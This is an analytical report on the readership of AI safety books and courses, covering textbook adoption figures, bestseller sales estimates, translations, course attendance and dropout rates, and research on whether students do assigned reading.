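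The chapters also vary in length. The one on complex systems takes about 1 hour 25 minutes and the one on collective action problems takes 2 hours 55 minutes. A participant with three hours a week could therefore finish any chapter in a week, but one with two hours could not always do so. A course that assigned only the first three chapters, on catastrophic risks, the basics of AI and the safety of single systems, would take participants just under six hours and leave out two-thirds of the textbook.

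BlueDot's technical course has two to three hours of reading and writing per unit, or 12 to 18 hours altogether, plus 12 hours of discussion. Writing takes up a large part of the 12 to 18 hours. BlueDot publishes both a total time and a reading time for nine of the sections counted above. The course outline lists 11 hours 20 minutes for these nine sections, and the readings and videos take 6 hours 5 minutes, or 54% of that.

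The Atlas has about 600 pages, which would take 20 hours to read at two minutes a page. BlueDot's timed core items take about eight hours. In that time, a participant could read about 240 pages of the Atlas, or 40% of it.

| Schedule | Length | Time needed to read all 600 pages |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course, part-time | 6 weeks | 3 h 20 min a week |
| UBC reading group | 7 weeks | 2 h 50 min a week |
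| AI Safety Collab | 8 weeks | 2 h 30 min a week |
| ML4Good bootcamp | 10 days | 2 h a day |

Two minutes a page may be too fast for the technical chapters and too slow for someone who skips to the summaries. Even so, the whole Atlas would probably not fit into BlueDot's six-week schedule, which has at most three hours a week for reading and writing combined. Participants in an eight-week programme could finish it if they did little else between meetings. At a bootcamp, participants would have to fit two hours of reading a day around a full timetable of classes, so they more likely read selected chapters.

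Lack of time only partly explains why BlueDot uses no book. Its introductory course has 15 hours of reading and writing, and participants who take the technical course afterwards have 27 to 33 hours across the two. Either textbook would fit into those hours if BlueDot cut most of the exercises and other readings. BlueDot has chosen to spend the time on shorter texts and writing.

### Preparation for research programmes

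BlueDot presents its technical course as preparation for more advanced programmes, including MATS, which is a mentored research fellowship, and ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which teaches the engineering skills that safety researchers need. These programmes influence what ambitious newcomers read, because people who hope to get in will probably study whatever seems likely to help.

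Coding exercises seem to matter more than books in ARENA. BlueDot links to part of ARENA's curriculum as an optional resource in its interpretability unit. The UBC group also ran a programme on the ARENA material, in which 15 participants met for four hours a week over seven weeks. They worked through notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code to complete, and got only halfway through the opening chapter. Their facilitator, a doctoral student who had taken part in MATS, thought that someone who had finished the notebooks and knew PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, should be able to lead such a group, and he didn't mention a safety book as preparation.

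MATS has published a curriculum for its fellowship discussion groups on how to decide which safety research to prioritise. The *Self-study* directory lists it beside both textbooks as a resource for independent readers. The directory's entries for MATS and ARENA name no safety book, but they are only a sentence or two long and may leave out prerequisites, so they are weak evidence about what applicants should read.

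## Downloads, sales and translations

Course lists miss people who read a book on their own. Figures for sales, downloads and website visits include these readers, but also people who never get past the first page. Most published figures for AI safety books come from their authors and publishers, who count different things, sometimes under the same name.

### Hendrycks's textbook

The firmest figure for Hendrycks's textbook is the enrolment on its first online course, which had 240 participants in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #45* (2024). The Center runs the course, so it can count participants directly, but the figure includes participants who didn't do the reading. The course ran again in spring and summer 2025. If each of those groups also had 240 participants, the total would be 720, but they may have been larger or smaller.

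The newsletter had more than 24,000 subscribers by the end of 2024, about 100 times the number of people on the course. Subscribing takes a minute, which is much less of a commitment than a course that lasts weeks. Many subscribers probably work in the field already.

The only download figure here is much smaller, at 120 downloads of Hendrycks's book through the ebook site unglue.it. All were PDFs from the OAPEN Library, an online collection of free academic books. The figure covers only people who clicked a link on unglue.it, so it leaves out anyone who went straight to OAPEN or the publisher, Taylor & Francis, or who used the book's website, printed edition or audiobook. The first online course alone had twice as many participants as unglue.it had downloads, so the number of people who have opened the book is almost certainly far higher than 120.

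A download total from Taylor & Francis would be hard to interpret for a different reason. The publisher offers Hendrycks's eight chapters as separate files, so eight downloads could come from one person collecting the whole book or from eight people who each want only the chapter on governance. Counts for each chapter would be more useful, because they would show whether people mostly download the first chapter or go on to the later ones.

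### The Atlas's headline numbers

The figures for the *AI Safety Atlas* are larger and have grown quickly. According to its early 2025 funding request on Manifund, over 400 students had adopted the material in six months. CeSIA later reported more than 1,000 students "directly reached" and 7,300 independent readers a year. The largest claim is in an undated comment on the Manifund profile of Segerie, CeSIA's director. The commenter asks another project to avoid the name "The AI Safety Atlas" because "thousands of students a year" already use the textbook.

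The first two sources break their student numbers down by programme, so it is possible to check the sums.

| Programme | Funding application, early 2025 | CeSIA's later page |
|---|---|---|
| ENS courses in Paris | About 100 a year | About 100 a year |
| UBC group in Vancouver | 30–50 | 30–50 per cohort |
| ML4Good bootcamps | 250 a year | 250 a year |
| AI Safety Collab | About 80 | More than 300 in one quarter of 2025 |
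| Sum of the programmes | 460–480 | At least 680–700 |
| Headline figure | More than 400 in six months | More than 1,000, no period given |

The programmes in the application add up to more than 400 students, but 350 of those are annual figures. If the ENS students and bootcamp participants were spread evenly over the year, only 175 would fall in any six months, and the total would be about 285 to 305. If ENS taught all 100 of its students in those six months, the total would be 335 to 355. It could still have reached 400 if most of the year's bootcamps also fell in that half, but the writers more likely described roughly a year's students as six months' worth.

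The total in the later list is about 220 students higher, all from the AI Safety Collab, and the figures for the other three programmes are unchanged. CeSIA adds the Collab's 300 participants in the second quarter of 2025 to ML4Good's 250 a year to get an annual total of 550. That total is correct if the Collab ran only one round that year, but too low if it ran more. CeSIA's figure of 150 university students is the top of a range, since 100 in Paris and 30 to 50 in Vancouver make 130 to 150.

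The listed programmes therefore account for at most about 700 students a year, and the headline figure is at least 300 higher. CeSIA may be counting everyone since the project began. Adding the programmes in the early application to those on the later page gives between 1,140 and 1,180 students, which would be enough to explain the headline figure. But the two lists may partly cover the same year, and the sum would then count some students twice. Someone who took the Collab's online course and then went to an ML4Good bootcamp would also count twice.

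The figure of 7,300 is weaker because it is a projection from website analytics, not a count. CeSIA labels these people "Independent Readers", but the caption describes them as "yearly independent learners and students". If that includes students on courses, the figure overlaps with the 1,000 students reached, and the number of people reading on their own could be nearer 6,300. Adding the two headline figures would give 8,300 readers, 88% of them from the projection.

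CeSIA doesn't explain how it made the projection. 7,300 a year is 20 a day, so it could be a daily average of visitors multiplied by 365. In that case, someone who visited on ten days would count as ten readers. A projection from monthly visitors would also count repeat visitors more than once, though less often, and most analytics software counts a person's phone and laptop as two visitors. But website figures also leave out people who read a PDF that a friend or teacher sent them.

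"Thousands of students a year" would mean at least 2,000, nearly three times the number in the listed programmes. CeSIA expected the Collab to grow to more than 1,000 participants, but 1,000 there, plus 250 at bootcamps and 150 at universities, would total only 1,400. The claim could be true if other programmes have since adopted the book, or if the commenter counted website visitors as students. The commenter gave no breakdown and was trying to show that the name was already well known.

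All of these figures count students who enrolled, whether or not they read the textbook. Still, 700 students a year is a respectable audience for a textbook written largely by one full-time author, and almost three times the 240 on the first Hendrycks course.

### A week on the bestseller list

A trade book can reach many more people, but its publisher usually keeps the sales figures private. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a *New York Times* bestseller that reached number 7, but does not say how many copies were sold. Several searches found no published total.

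*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on its hardcover nonfiction list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One reader replied that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what the ranking implied about sales. Another answered that bookshops give the list some weight when deciding what to stock, but gave no sales figure.

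The hardcover ranking dates from 5 October 2025, when the book was new to the list (The Bestseller Observatory, *Hardcover Nonfiction*, 2025). The newspaper publishes its lists about two weeks after the sales, so this one covered the week ending 20 September. Because the book came out on 16 September, its rank reflects five days in the shops and several months of pre-orders.

The book had dropped out of the top 15 by the next list, dated 12 October, which LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) reproduces. It was also absent from LibraryAware's copy of the 19 October list. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which was one place above it on 5 October, had by then spent 78 weeks on the list.

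The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* prints sales figures with its rankings, so readers can estimate how many copies a place on the list represents. The figures come from BookScan, which collects sales of printed books from American shops and distributors. In the week ending 6 September, the tenth-placed hardcover sold 5,422 copies and the 25th sold 2,530 (*Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction*, 2025).

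These numbers fit what the publisher told Soares and his coauthor. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares told LessWrong readers that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of becoming a bestseller and that 20,000 would be a big deal. In the first week of September, 10,000 sales would have put a book in sixth place and 20,000 in fourth.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably sold fewer than 10,000 American hardcovers in its first week, because it was not among that week's ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers in Publishers Weekly (2025). A book could be eighth on the newspaper's list and still miss the magazine's top ten, because five of the magazine's ten places went to cookbooks, diet books and self-help, which do not appear on the newspaper's list.

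Sales of the leading books rose during September. The 25th-place book on one list sold 2,530 copies, and the 25th-place book three weeks later sold 3,694, or 46% more, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). If sales in tenth place rose by the same proportion, a book would have needed to sell about 7,900 copies to reach the top ten.

The lower end of the estimate is based on *Successful Failure*, a memoir by the comedian Kevin Fredericks, which sold 3,767 copies in the week ending 27 September and was 13th on the newspaper's hardcover list. A book in eighth place would normally have sold more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares's book therefore probably sold between 4,000 and 8,000 hardcovers in the United States in its launch week, and fewer than 4,000 the week after, when it was off the list. The estimate relies on figures from neighbouring weeks and excludes e-books, audiobooks and sales in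 other countries.

### Why most buyers are not entering the field

Many of the first buyers already knew the argument. Soares announced the book on LessWrong and told regular readers that its content wouldn't surprise people who knew the authors' earlier work. He still asked them to pre-order, since early orders affect how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display them. One person who pre-ordered looked forward to reading the book, but also described the order as a very cheap way to influence the future.

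The campaign also reached the effective altruism movement's forum, where *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, recommended the book. MIRI (2026) later told its newsletter readers that without their help the book might never have become a bestseller. Nobody has published the share of early copies that went to such supporters, but if they bought a few thousand, that would be a large part of the 4,000 to 8,000 hardcovers sold in the United States in launch week.

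These supporters were not the intended audience. *More Was Possible*, a critical review by Collier, says the book is for people who haven't already read millions of words of debate about AI safety. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It also says that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and that its main purpose was to raise an alarm, so recruiting students or researchers was at most a secondary aim.

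Members of the public who read the book are newcomers to the subject, at least briefly, but most don't plan to take a course or change jobs.

A small share of a large readership could matter. Suppose a trade book sells 50,000 copies and 1% of the buyers go on to study AI safety seriously (both figures are invented). That would be 500 people, not far below the 700 or so a year in all the programmes that CeSIA lists for the Atlas. At 0.1%, it would be 50. Sales figures can't show which share is closer to the truth, because they don't record what buyers do afterwards.

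In a comment under Soares's announcement, a person who had hardly followed AI since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote that a worried friend had mentioned the book. The commenter wanted a digital copy that day and asked why the authors were waiting four months to release it. A MIRI employee replied that a large publisher needed the time and that self-publishing would have meant a smaller audience. The employee also recommended several free pieces to read in the meantime, including MIRI's overview, "The Problem", and said that having something shorter and free mattered a lot. Interest in a book can thus lead newcomers to articles first, and by September some of them may have felt they no longer needed the book.

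Far more people have encountered the argument in interviews than in print. According to MIRI, the authors' interviews and other appearances have millions of views. A view can last a few seconds, and one person may watch several interviews, so view counts are even harder to compare with the number of readers than sales figures are.

### Guesses about a full year of sales

The nearest thing to a first-year sales total is a forecast from Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money. Prices on the question *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* implied a 78% chance that worldwide first-year sales would be between 20,000 and 99,999 copies, an 18% chance of between 100,000 and 499,999, and a 0.3% chance of fewer than 20,000.

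The page also displays an expected figure of 201,991 copies, which is an average over all the possible outcomes. Bettors left a combined 2% probability on sales of more than a million. If each range is counted at its midpoint, and the open-ended top one at 5 million, that 2% adds about 68,000 copies to the average. Several bettors pointed out this flaw and explained that betting an unlikely outcome down from 2% to zero earns little. The most likely range is a better guide, although none of these numbers comes from sales data.

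In the same discussion, one bettor wrote, without giving a source, that *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book on the future of AI, had each sold about 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year. If that is roughly right, the newer book would need to sell many more copies after its launch to match *Superintelligence*, which came out when far fewer people were thinking about AI.

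The bettor also tried to estimate sales from the number of reader ratings. *Replacing Guilt*, an earlier book by Soares, had 253 ratings on the book review site Goodreads. At 20 sales per rating, that would mean about 5,000 copies, but the bettor thought this was too high because the authors' followers are unusually keen to leave reviews. The method doesn't work for free works such as Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online fan fiction with 17,937 ratings.

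For the same reason, we can learn little about the readership of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from its 78 ratings on Apple Books, which average 4.7 out of 5.

### Translations

A translation makes a book easier to read for newcomers who struggle with English, and it shows that a publisher abroad expected to find buyers. The editions below are for the newest trade book and the Atlas. MIRI gave some release dates in March 2026 and a fuller list of published editions in June, in *Announcing* (2026).

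| Book and language | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian | Published | By 19 March 2026 |
| Dutch | Published | Release date 24 March 2026 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Published | Release date 2 April 2026 |
| Japanese | Published | Release date 22 April 2026 |
| Korean | Published | By 30 June 2026 |
| German, Mandarin | Planned as of June 2026 | Expected later in 2026 |
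| *AI Safety Atlas*: Chinese | Planned as of early 2025 | Depended on a €134,000 budget |
| Further languages | Planned as of early 2025 | Depended on a €183,000 budget |

The trade book had seven published translations within ten months of release. MIRI values them mainly as a step towards political support for international agreements, and has asked readers for contacts who could promote the book in the new markets. MIRI has not published sales figures for any of the editions.

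The Atlas had a more educational purpose. Its writers wanted closer ties with AI safety groups in other countries, particularly Chinese ones, and made Mandarin their first priority. They said on Manifund that they wanted to pay professionals because AI tools could produce a basic translation but not always a good one. Their two smaller budgets, of €47,000 and €94,000, did not include a Chinese edition. For the largest budget, they promised five professional translations in one part of the application and three languages in another. Volunteers had also offered to help with French, German and Portuguese.

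The Chinese edition of the Atlas should be counted as planned until there is evidence that it was finished, because an application is evidence only of what its writers hoped to do. The textbook would also need more upkeep in translation than Yudkowsky and Soares's trade book, whose text is fixed in print. The Atlas's writers keep revising their chapters, and each revision would make the translations a little more out of date.

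### What data on reading would add

Website records could resolve several questions that sales and enrolment figures leave open. The Atlas and Hendrycks's textbook are both online in separate chapters, so their publishers could report how many visitors open the first chapter and how many of those later open the fifth. If 1,000 people opened the first and 80 of them opened the fifth, at most 8% of the 1,000 could have read both. CeSIA uses analytics for its projection of 7,300 readers, but its page gives no figures for individual chapters.

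The time people spend on a page would help separate readers from people who close the tab at once. However, it overstates reading when someone leaves a chapter open and goes to lunch, and understates it when someone downloads the PDF and reads that instead. Publishers could reduce the first error by recording how far down the page people scroll.

Audiobook services can usually tell how much of a recording each listener has played. For Hendrycks's textbook, which is on Spotify, this data could show what share of the people who start the 17-hour recording reach the last chapter. That share would probably be closer to the true reading rate than a download count would, although people can leave a recording playing without paying attention, and those who choose audio may differ from those who choose text.

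The Atlas asks readers to rate each chapter, including how clear the writing is and how well they think they understood it. In early 2025 the newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7, against a target of 4.5 for understanding and for readers' willingness to recommend the book. The Atlas didn't publish how many people answered. It also acknowledged that text might not be the best way to learn the subject, and said its writers would move towards other formats if usage data supported it.

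## What participants read during a course

Course organisers have more information than publishers because they know who enrolled and who still attends in the last week. They have published ratings of individual readings, attendance figures and participants' own estimates of the hours they spent. These records don't directly measure how much participants read, but they come closer than sales or download figures do.

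### BlueDot's alignment course in 2024

The most detailed record covers an alignment course that BlueDot ran in March 2024, with weekly readings and discussions followed by a four-week project. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants rated the core resources 4.35 out of 5 on average, across 6,118 ratings. All resources averaged 4.27 across 8,400 ratings, so the 2,282 ratings of non-core material must have averaged about 4.1.

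The optional resources rarely had more than 20 readers each, excluding items that had once been core or that an exercise referred to, since people had another reason to open those. Jones notes that the true numbers could be higher because some participants may have read optional items without marking them off. He still concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core list. A book added to the optional resources is therefore likely to have few readers.

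The review of the curriculum doesn't give the number of participants, so the figure of 20 readers is hard to interpret. One Manifund application for the *AI Safety Atlas* puts a BlueDot intake at roughly 200. At that size, 20 readers would be 10% of the course, and each participant would have rated about 31 core resources on average. With 400 participants, the figures would be 5% and 15 resources.

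The high ratings are weak evidence of how many people did the reading. Participants who skip a paper have no opinion of it to record, and those who give up after two pages may not bother to rate it. People who dropped out in week three never rated the readings for week seven, so the later averages come from the participants who coped best with the earlier weeks. A difficult text can therefore score well because the people who would have rated it poorly gave up on it without rating it.

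This may have happened in BlueDot's next alignment course, which began in June 2024. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that the interpretability session had the highest resource ratings of any week but also drew the most complaints in the final survey. Several participants said its readings were very tricky, and some wanted BlueDot to spread them over two weeks. The people who got through the material seem to have liked it a great deal.

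BlueDot sent its March survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out early, which is better practice than asking only those who finished. In 63% of responses, people named the resources and exercises among the most valuable parts of the course. A few said the readings took longer than BlueDot had estimated. After the June course, Jones acknowledged that the estimates for technical readings were often too low.

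### How many people are still attending

Most people who leave a course probably stop doing its readings, so attendance is a rough upper limit on the share of participants who keep up with the readings. The limit is rough because someone can read the week's texts and miss the meeting.

In March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last session of the reading phase, according to Jones, and only 39% attended the last project session. His best estimate for the previous alignment course, in early 2023, is 44% at the end of the reading phase. In June 2024 the figure was 67%, which Jones thinks may be lower because BlueDot had added a week of material. (The June review gives 71% for March instead of 74%, without explaining the difference.)

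Effective Altruism Cambridge ran an earlier version of the same course online in the summer of 2021, with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Each week for seven weeks, participants had about two hours of reading and then a 90-minute discussion in groups of about five. Around 120 participants (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

The 83 people who completed the feedback form, half of the total, reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the programme. Excluding the discussion, that was 3.3 hours, well over the two hours of assigned reading. The people who did least were probably less likely to fill in the form. One participant claimed to have read all the core texts and 90% of the optional ones, and to have summarised every text. The facilitators were chosen for their knowledge, but the 15 who answered estimated that they had read an average of only 68% of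 the core list before the programme began.

AIS Collab Germany, the German part of the AI Safety Collab, reported a steeper decline in attendance in two rounds of its eight-week programme. In winter 2023, weekly attendance fell from about 90% to about 40%. In summer 2024 it fell from 78% to 38% and then recovered to 48% at the end. Participants reported preparing for 135 minutes a week in the first round and 145 in the second, but only 18 of 63 people answered the first survey and 8 of 60 the second.

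The German figures also depend on whom the organisers count. Of the 118 people who applied in winter 2023, 55 never came to a session and 30 completed the course. Those 30 were 48% of the people who attended at least once, but 25% of those who applied. The organisers report that 236 of 312 accepted applicants joined a group in spring 2025, but they left the attendance and completion figures blank.

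Student groups in the United States report similar losses. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a post by organisers of the two groups, describes an introductory programme that enrolled about 130 people in autumn 2022. About 60 of them were still attending when the post appeared. At Georgia Tech in the academic year 2025–26, the policy groups ended at 85% of their original size and the technical groups at 50%.

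| Programme | What the organisers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Cambridge, summer 2021 | Attended at least 75% of discussions | 71% |
| Harvard and MIT groups, autumn 2022 | Still attending late in the programme | About 46% |
| BlueDot, early 2023 | Attended the last reading session | 44% (estimate) |
| AI Safety Collab Germany, winter 2023 | Attended in week 8 | About 40% |
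| BlueDot, March 2024 | Attended the last reading session | 74% |
| AI Safety Collab Germany, summer 2024 | Attended at the end | About 48% |
| BlueDot, June 2024 | Attended the last reading session | 67% |
| Georgia Tech, 2025–26, technical | Group size at the end against the start | 50% |
| Georgia Tech, 2025–26, policy | Group size at the end against the start | 85% |

The Atlas's application on Manifund describes heavier losses. Markov Grey, the Atlas's main author, took part in five groups that used BlueDot's curriculum, as a participant and as a facilitator. Half the participants had usually left by the fourth week, and by the last week often only two or three out of 10 to 12 were still coming regularly. That is 17% to 30%, lower than any figure in the table.

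Grey was raising money for a textbook to replace these readings, and five groups are a small sample. But a participant in BlueDot's March 2024 course also remembered only two or three people attending regularly, though Jones calls that round the best attended so far. BlueDot let people switch groups when their plans changed, so one group could shrink even if attendance across the course didn't fall.

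All of BlueDot Impact's attendance figures here are from courses that lasted about three months, including the project. People can now finish its main introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, in five days or five weeks, which leaves less time to drop out. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people finish the current courses.

### Reading at home or in the meeting

Participants who come to every meeting may still not do the reading. At a workshop in August 2024, part of a study that drew on 13 university AI safety groups, about 15 organisers considered this problem. They voted nine to two that participants should read during the session, and nobody asked to debate the point further. They said that many participants don't read thoroughly at home and that people remember a text better when they discuss it straight away. They also recommended printed copies, because people reading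 on laptops can easily switch to other work.

Eleven experienced people voted on what they thought groups should do, but they had not measured how much anyone read. At the time, many groups, perhaps most, still asked participants to read at home.

By contrast, an organiser at the University of Buenos Aires found that most participants read the material before class but almost none did the exercises. The group began splitting up at the start of each session so that people who had done the work could discuss open questions while the others heard a short summary.

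The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The workshop organisers complained that people did not read thoroughly, while in Buenos Aires a participant who skims an article on the bus may be counted as having read it. The exercises also need written answers, so it is easier to see who has skipped them than who has skipped the reading.

Participants in the 2021 programme neglected their exercises too, and rated them 5.74 out of 10, against 7.48 for the readings. Some said their facilitators never asked about the exercises, so they felt no need to do them. BlueDot had more success in 2024 with an activity in which each person researched a topic and explained it to another group member. According to Jones, participants said this gave them a reason to prepare, although it went badly when a partner had not done the work. In both cases, people seem to have prepared what they expected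 to need in the meeting.

The Harvard and MIT groups had already moved all their introductory reading into meetings in 2022, replacing seven weeks of 90-minute discussions with ten weeks of two-hour meetings with food. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* says that comprehension and discussion both became much better, though it doesn't mention a test. More than half of the people who enrolled still left, and reading in meetings can only ensure that those who attend have looked at the text.

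MIT AI Alignment still assigned no outside work in summer 2026. Participants at Georgia Tech often skipped the required readings in 2025–26, and the organisers are considering moving the readings back into longer sessions. Central Michigan University's Office of Curriculum and Instructional Support (2026) gives similar advice for ordinary university classes. It recommends spending the first 10 to 15 minutes on reading, which gives students who arrive unprepared a chance to catch up.

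The only detailed student feedback on a university safety course comes from Barak's course at Harvard in autumn 2025. Harvard (2025) surveyed the course's 65 students, and the 32 who answered a question about workload reported a median of five hours a week outside class, including projects. One student reported a usual load of one or two hours a week, plus 10 to 15 hours in total for the projects. Another asked for excerpts instead of whole papers because, with more than 150 pages to read, "people start skimming early". At two minutes a page, 150 pages would take five hours, which equals the median weekly time for all work outside class.

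Students at Harvard read the texts on Perusall, a website where a class can annotate a document together. Several praised it, and the 34 students who chose to answer rated the course materials 4.41 out of 5 on average. As with BlueDot's ratings, this average leaves out everyone who didn't answer.

### Students who skip assigned reading

There is much more research on reading by university students than by participants in AI safety courses. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) summarises the research on university students, reporting that as few as 27% complete the reading before class and that 72% admit they rarely or never read on schedule. The 27% figure is the low end of a range, and results vary with the course and with how researchers measure reading.

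Surprise quizzes are one way to check whether students did the reading. *It's a lot to take in*, a study of undergraduates' experiences with assigned reading, cites Burchfield and Sappington's analysis of quiz results from 910 psychology students at a small American university between 1981 and 1997. They found that students completed less of the reading over the period, and that on a typical day fewer than a third had done it. Students can lie more easily on a questionnaire than on a quiz, but a student who read the chapter and forgot it can still fail the quiz.

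It is easier to ask students what they have read. In one genetics course, students reported on their reading every week. Overall, 54.4% said they had done none of the reading before the lecture and 33.3% said they had done some, according to The Teaching Professor, a publication for university teachers. The remaining 12% or so presumably did all of it. The course had two prerequisites, so these students were not beginners. Students who want to look diligent have a reason to exaggerate how much they read, so such an unflattering answer is fairly believable.

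Estimates of reading time may be less reliable. The Teaching Professor's *The Time Students Spend Doing the Reading* describes a survey of more than 1,100 students who took 17 credits on average and reported reading 7.52 hours a week. That is about 80 minutes a week for a three-credit course.

E-book records give a much lower figure. ScienceBlog's *Digital textbook analytics can predict student outcomes* reports that the 236 students Junco and Clem followed at Texas A&M University–San Antonio read their digital textbooks for nearly 7.5 hours, spread over 11 days, in a 16-week semester. That is about 28 minutes a week, roughly a third of the self-reported figure. The two groups were at different institutions and the survey covered all kinds of reading, so exaggeration can't account for the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about the 135 to 145 minutes that participants reported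 in Germany.

Newer software records more than time. *Is Log-Traced Engagement Enough?* (2026) explains that *BookRoll*, an e-book platform, can log highlights, notes and the percentage of the material a student has covered. The study turned each measure into a percentile rank, which compares students with one another. A student at the 90th percentile for material covered opened more of the text than most classmates, but could have opened all of it or only a third. A researcher would need the raw percentages to find a reading rate.

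Logs also don't show whether students split up the reading. In a survey of 62 student teachers, 37% said it was common to divide the readings among a group and exchange summaries, and only about 20% thought their classmates read everything (*Students' reading comprehension level and reading demands in teacher education programs*). Almost half believed they could pass with very little academic reading. Students can now get summaries from a chatbot instead of a group. *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support* (Fu, Wester and colleagues, 2026), which followed students for eight weeks, notes that more and more students use chatbots to support their academic reading. A participant could mark an article as read on BlueDot's website after seeing only a summary of it.

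One study is more encouraging. Students in a pathophysiology course had to prepare for case discussions, and about 84% named the textbook as their main resource. In 2019, 70% felt they had met their goals for studying before class, but this fell to 57% by 2021 (*The post-pandemic transformation in Pathophysiology teaching strategies*). Students could meet their own goals without finishing the assigned chapter, but the figures suggest that most will do some preparation when the class depends on it.

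It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI safety courses. Fellowship participants have volunteered and are presumably more interested than students taking genetics for credit, but they also have no grade to lose. In a recent survey of 1,594 student teachers, 65.4% said they read academic texts only for assignments or theses (*Reconceptualizing reading practices among pre-service teachers*). Most fellowships can't use grades to get participants to read, though they can withhold a certificate.

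### What a whole book would need

If participants often leave two hours of selected reading undone, a book of several hundred pages will need more support than a link on a syllabus. Part of the difficulty is that missed readings accumulate over a course. Suppose a course divides a book into eight weekly parts and 80% of participants read each part. If the same people read every week, 80% finish the book. If each person has an 80% chance of reading each week, regardless of what they did before, about 17% (0.8⁸) read all eight parts. Real groups fall somewhere between, because diligent people tend to stay diligent but almost everyone has a bad week.

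The same arithmetic applies to a reading list, but its texts are separate, so someone who skips a week may still be able to follow the next. A reader who skips the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* misses a step in its argument. The textbooks are closer to a reading list, since their chapters are more independent.

Participants also have little time to read. The students at Texas A&M–San Antonio spent 7.5 hours with their e-books. At two minutes a page, that is enough for 225 pages, which is nearly all of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but well under half of either textbook. The minority of German participants who answered the survey reported preparation that adds up to 18 or 19 hours over eight weeks. If they spent it all on reading, they could have covered 540 to 580 pages at the same rate, almost enough to finish the Atlas.

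Reading in meetings would suit a short trade book better than a textbook. The Harvard and MIT groups increased their meeting time from 10.5 hours to 20, which added 9.5 hours for reading and food. At two minutes a page, people could read 285 pages in that time if they didn't stop to eat. An organiser with a 600-page textbook would have to choose chapters or ask people to read at home as well.

Another problem with free online textbooks is that people can start at any page. *Teaching quantum computing with an interactive textbook* (2020) analysed page views for a free textbook about programming quantum computers. Views declined steadily through the sections meant to be read in order. About a quarter of the referrals to a later chapter came from search engines, so some readers probably came with a specific question. Readers of the Atlas may behave similarly.

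Newcomers may also have less practice reading whole books than earlier students. American high-school English teachers assigned an average of 2.81 complete books a year in 2024–25, down from four in 2008–09, according to surveys cited by Fortune (2026). The surveys covered 1,250 and 400 teachers, and people also learn to read long texts outside English classes.

A college can, however, get most of a class to read at least part of a book. One American college chose *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, Michael Pollan's book about food, for an entire class of students. A year later, 82.4% of them said they had read "some or all" of it, compared with 3.9% of other students (*Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*). The share who finished may have been much lower, since students who read only the first chapter could also give that answer.

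Course organisers can make participants more likely to do the reading in several ways. Quizzes during or after a reading can improve reading habits, according to research summarised in *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, while students tend to treat a text as optional when the teacher never mentions it in class. AIS Collab Germany recommends compulsory exercises and stricter requirements for certificates. TARA, an in-person programme with 14 sessions, takes a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returns 165 to people who attend at least ten sessions and complete a project, though a participant could meet those conditions without finishing a book.

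The Atlas argues that people fall behind partly because they have to chase links. If so, two hours of scattered posts could be more work than two hours of a textbook. The most common complaints it reports were about the pace and about estimated reading times that were far too low. In 2022 Grey started writing a one-page summary of every text on the syllabus, and other groups passed the summaries around. People who used them clearly wanted something easier to keep up with than the originals.

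BlueDot's experience gives this argument some support. Participants in March 2024 particularly appreciated an article in which BlueDot explained many ideas about supervising AI systems in one place, according to Jones. BlueDot had written it because its staff couldn't find a good alternative.

Attendance at the end of BlueDot's reading phase rose from about 44% in 2023 to 74% in 2024, while the course still consisted mostly of links. A course can therefore keep most of its participants without a textbook, but BlueDot changed several other things between the two courses, so the links' contribution to the rise is unknown. According to *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, some studies of university students favoured collections of excerpts by different authors over a textbook for engagement and critical thinking, while others found that the choice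 made little difference.

The German organisers took a practical view. They wanted consistent materials, and they recommended BlueDot's until "the custom textbook matures".

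## Book giveaways followed by surveys

People who give books away know how many copies they sent and can ask the recipients a few months later whether they read them, which publishers can rarely do with their customers. Most of the giveaways with published reading figures involved books about effective altruism, a movement from which many AI safety researchers came, so they are indirect evidence about AI safety books. But like newcomers who read alone, many recipients were meeting the ideas for the first time and had no course to keep them reading.

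### Who asked for a copy

Three giveaways offered *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. The best-documented one began in New Zealand in September 2016. In their write-up for Effective Altruism New Zealand, Whittington, Low and Allis say people requested the book through an online form after hearing about it at talks, on Facebook or from friends. The organization took about eight months to give away 250 copies. After exhausting its own networks, it relied more on conferences, where perhaps 30% to 50% of people accepted a book.

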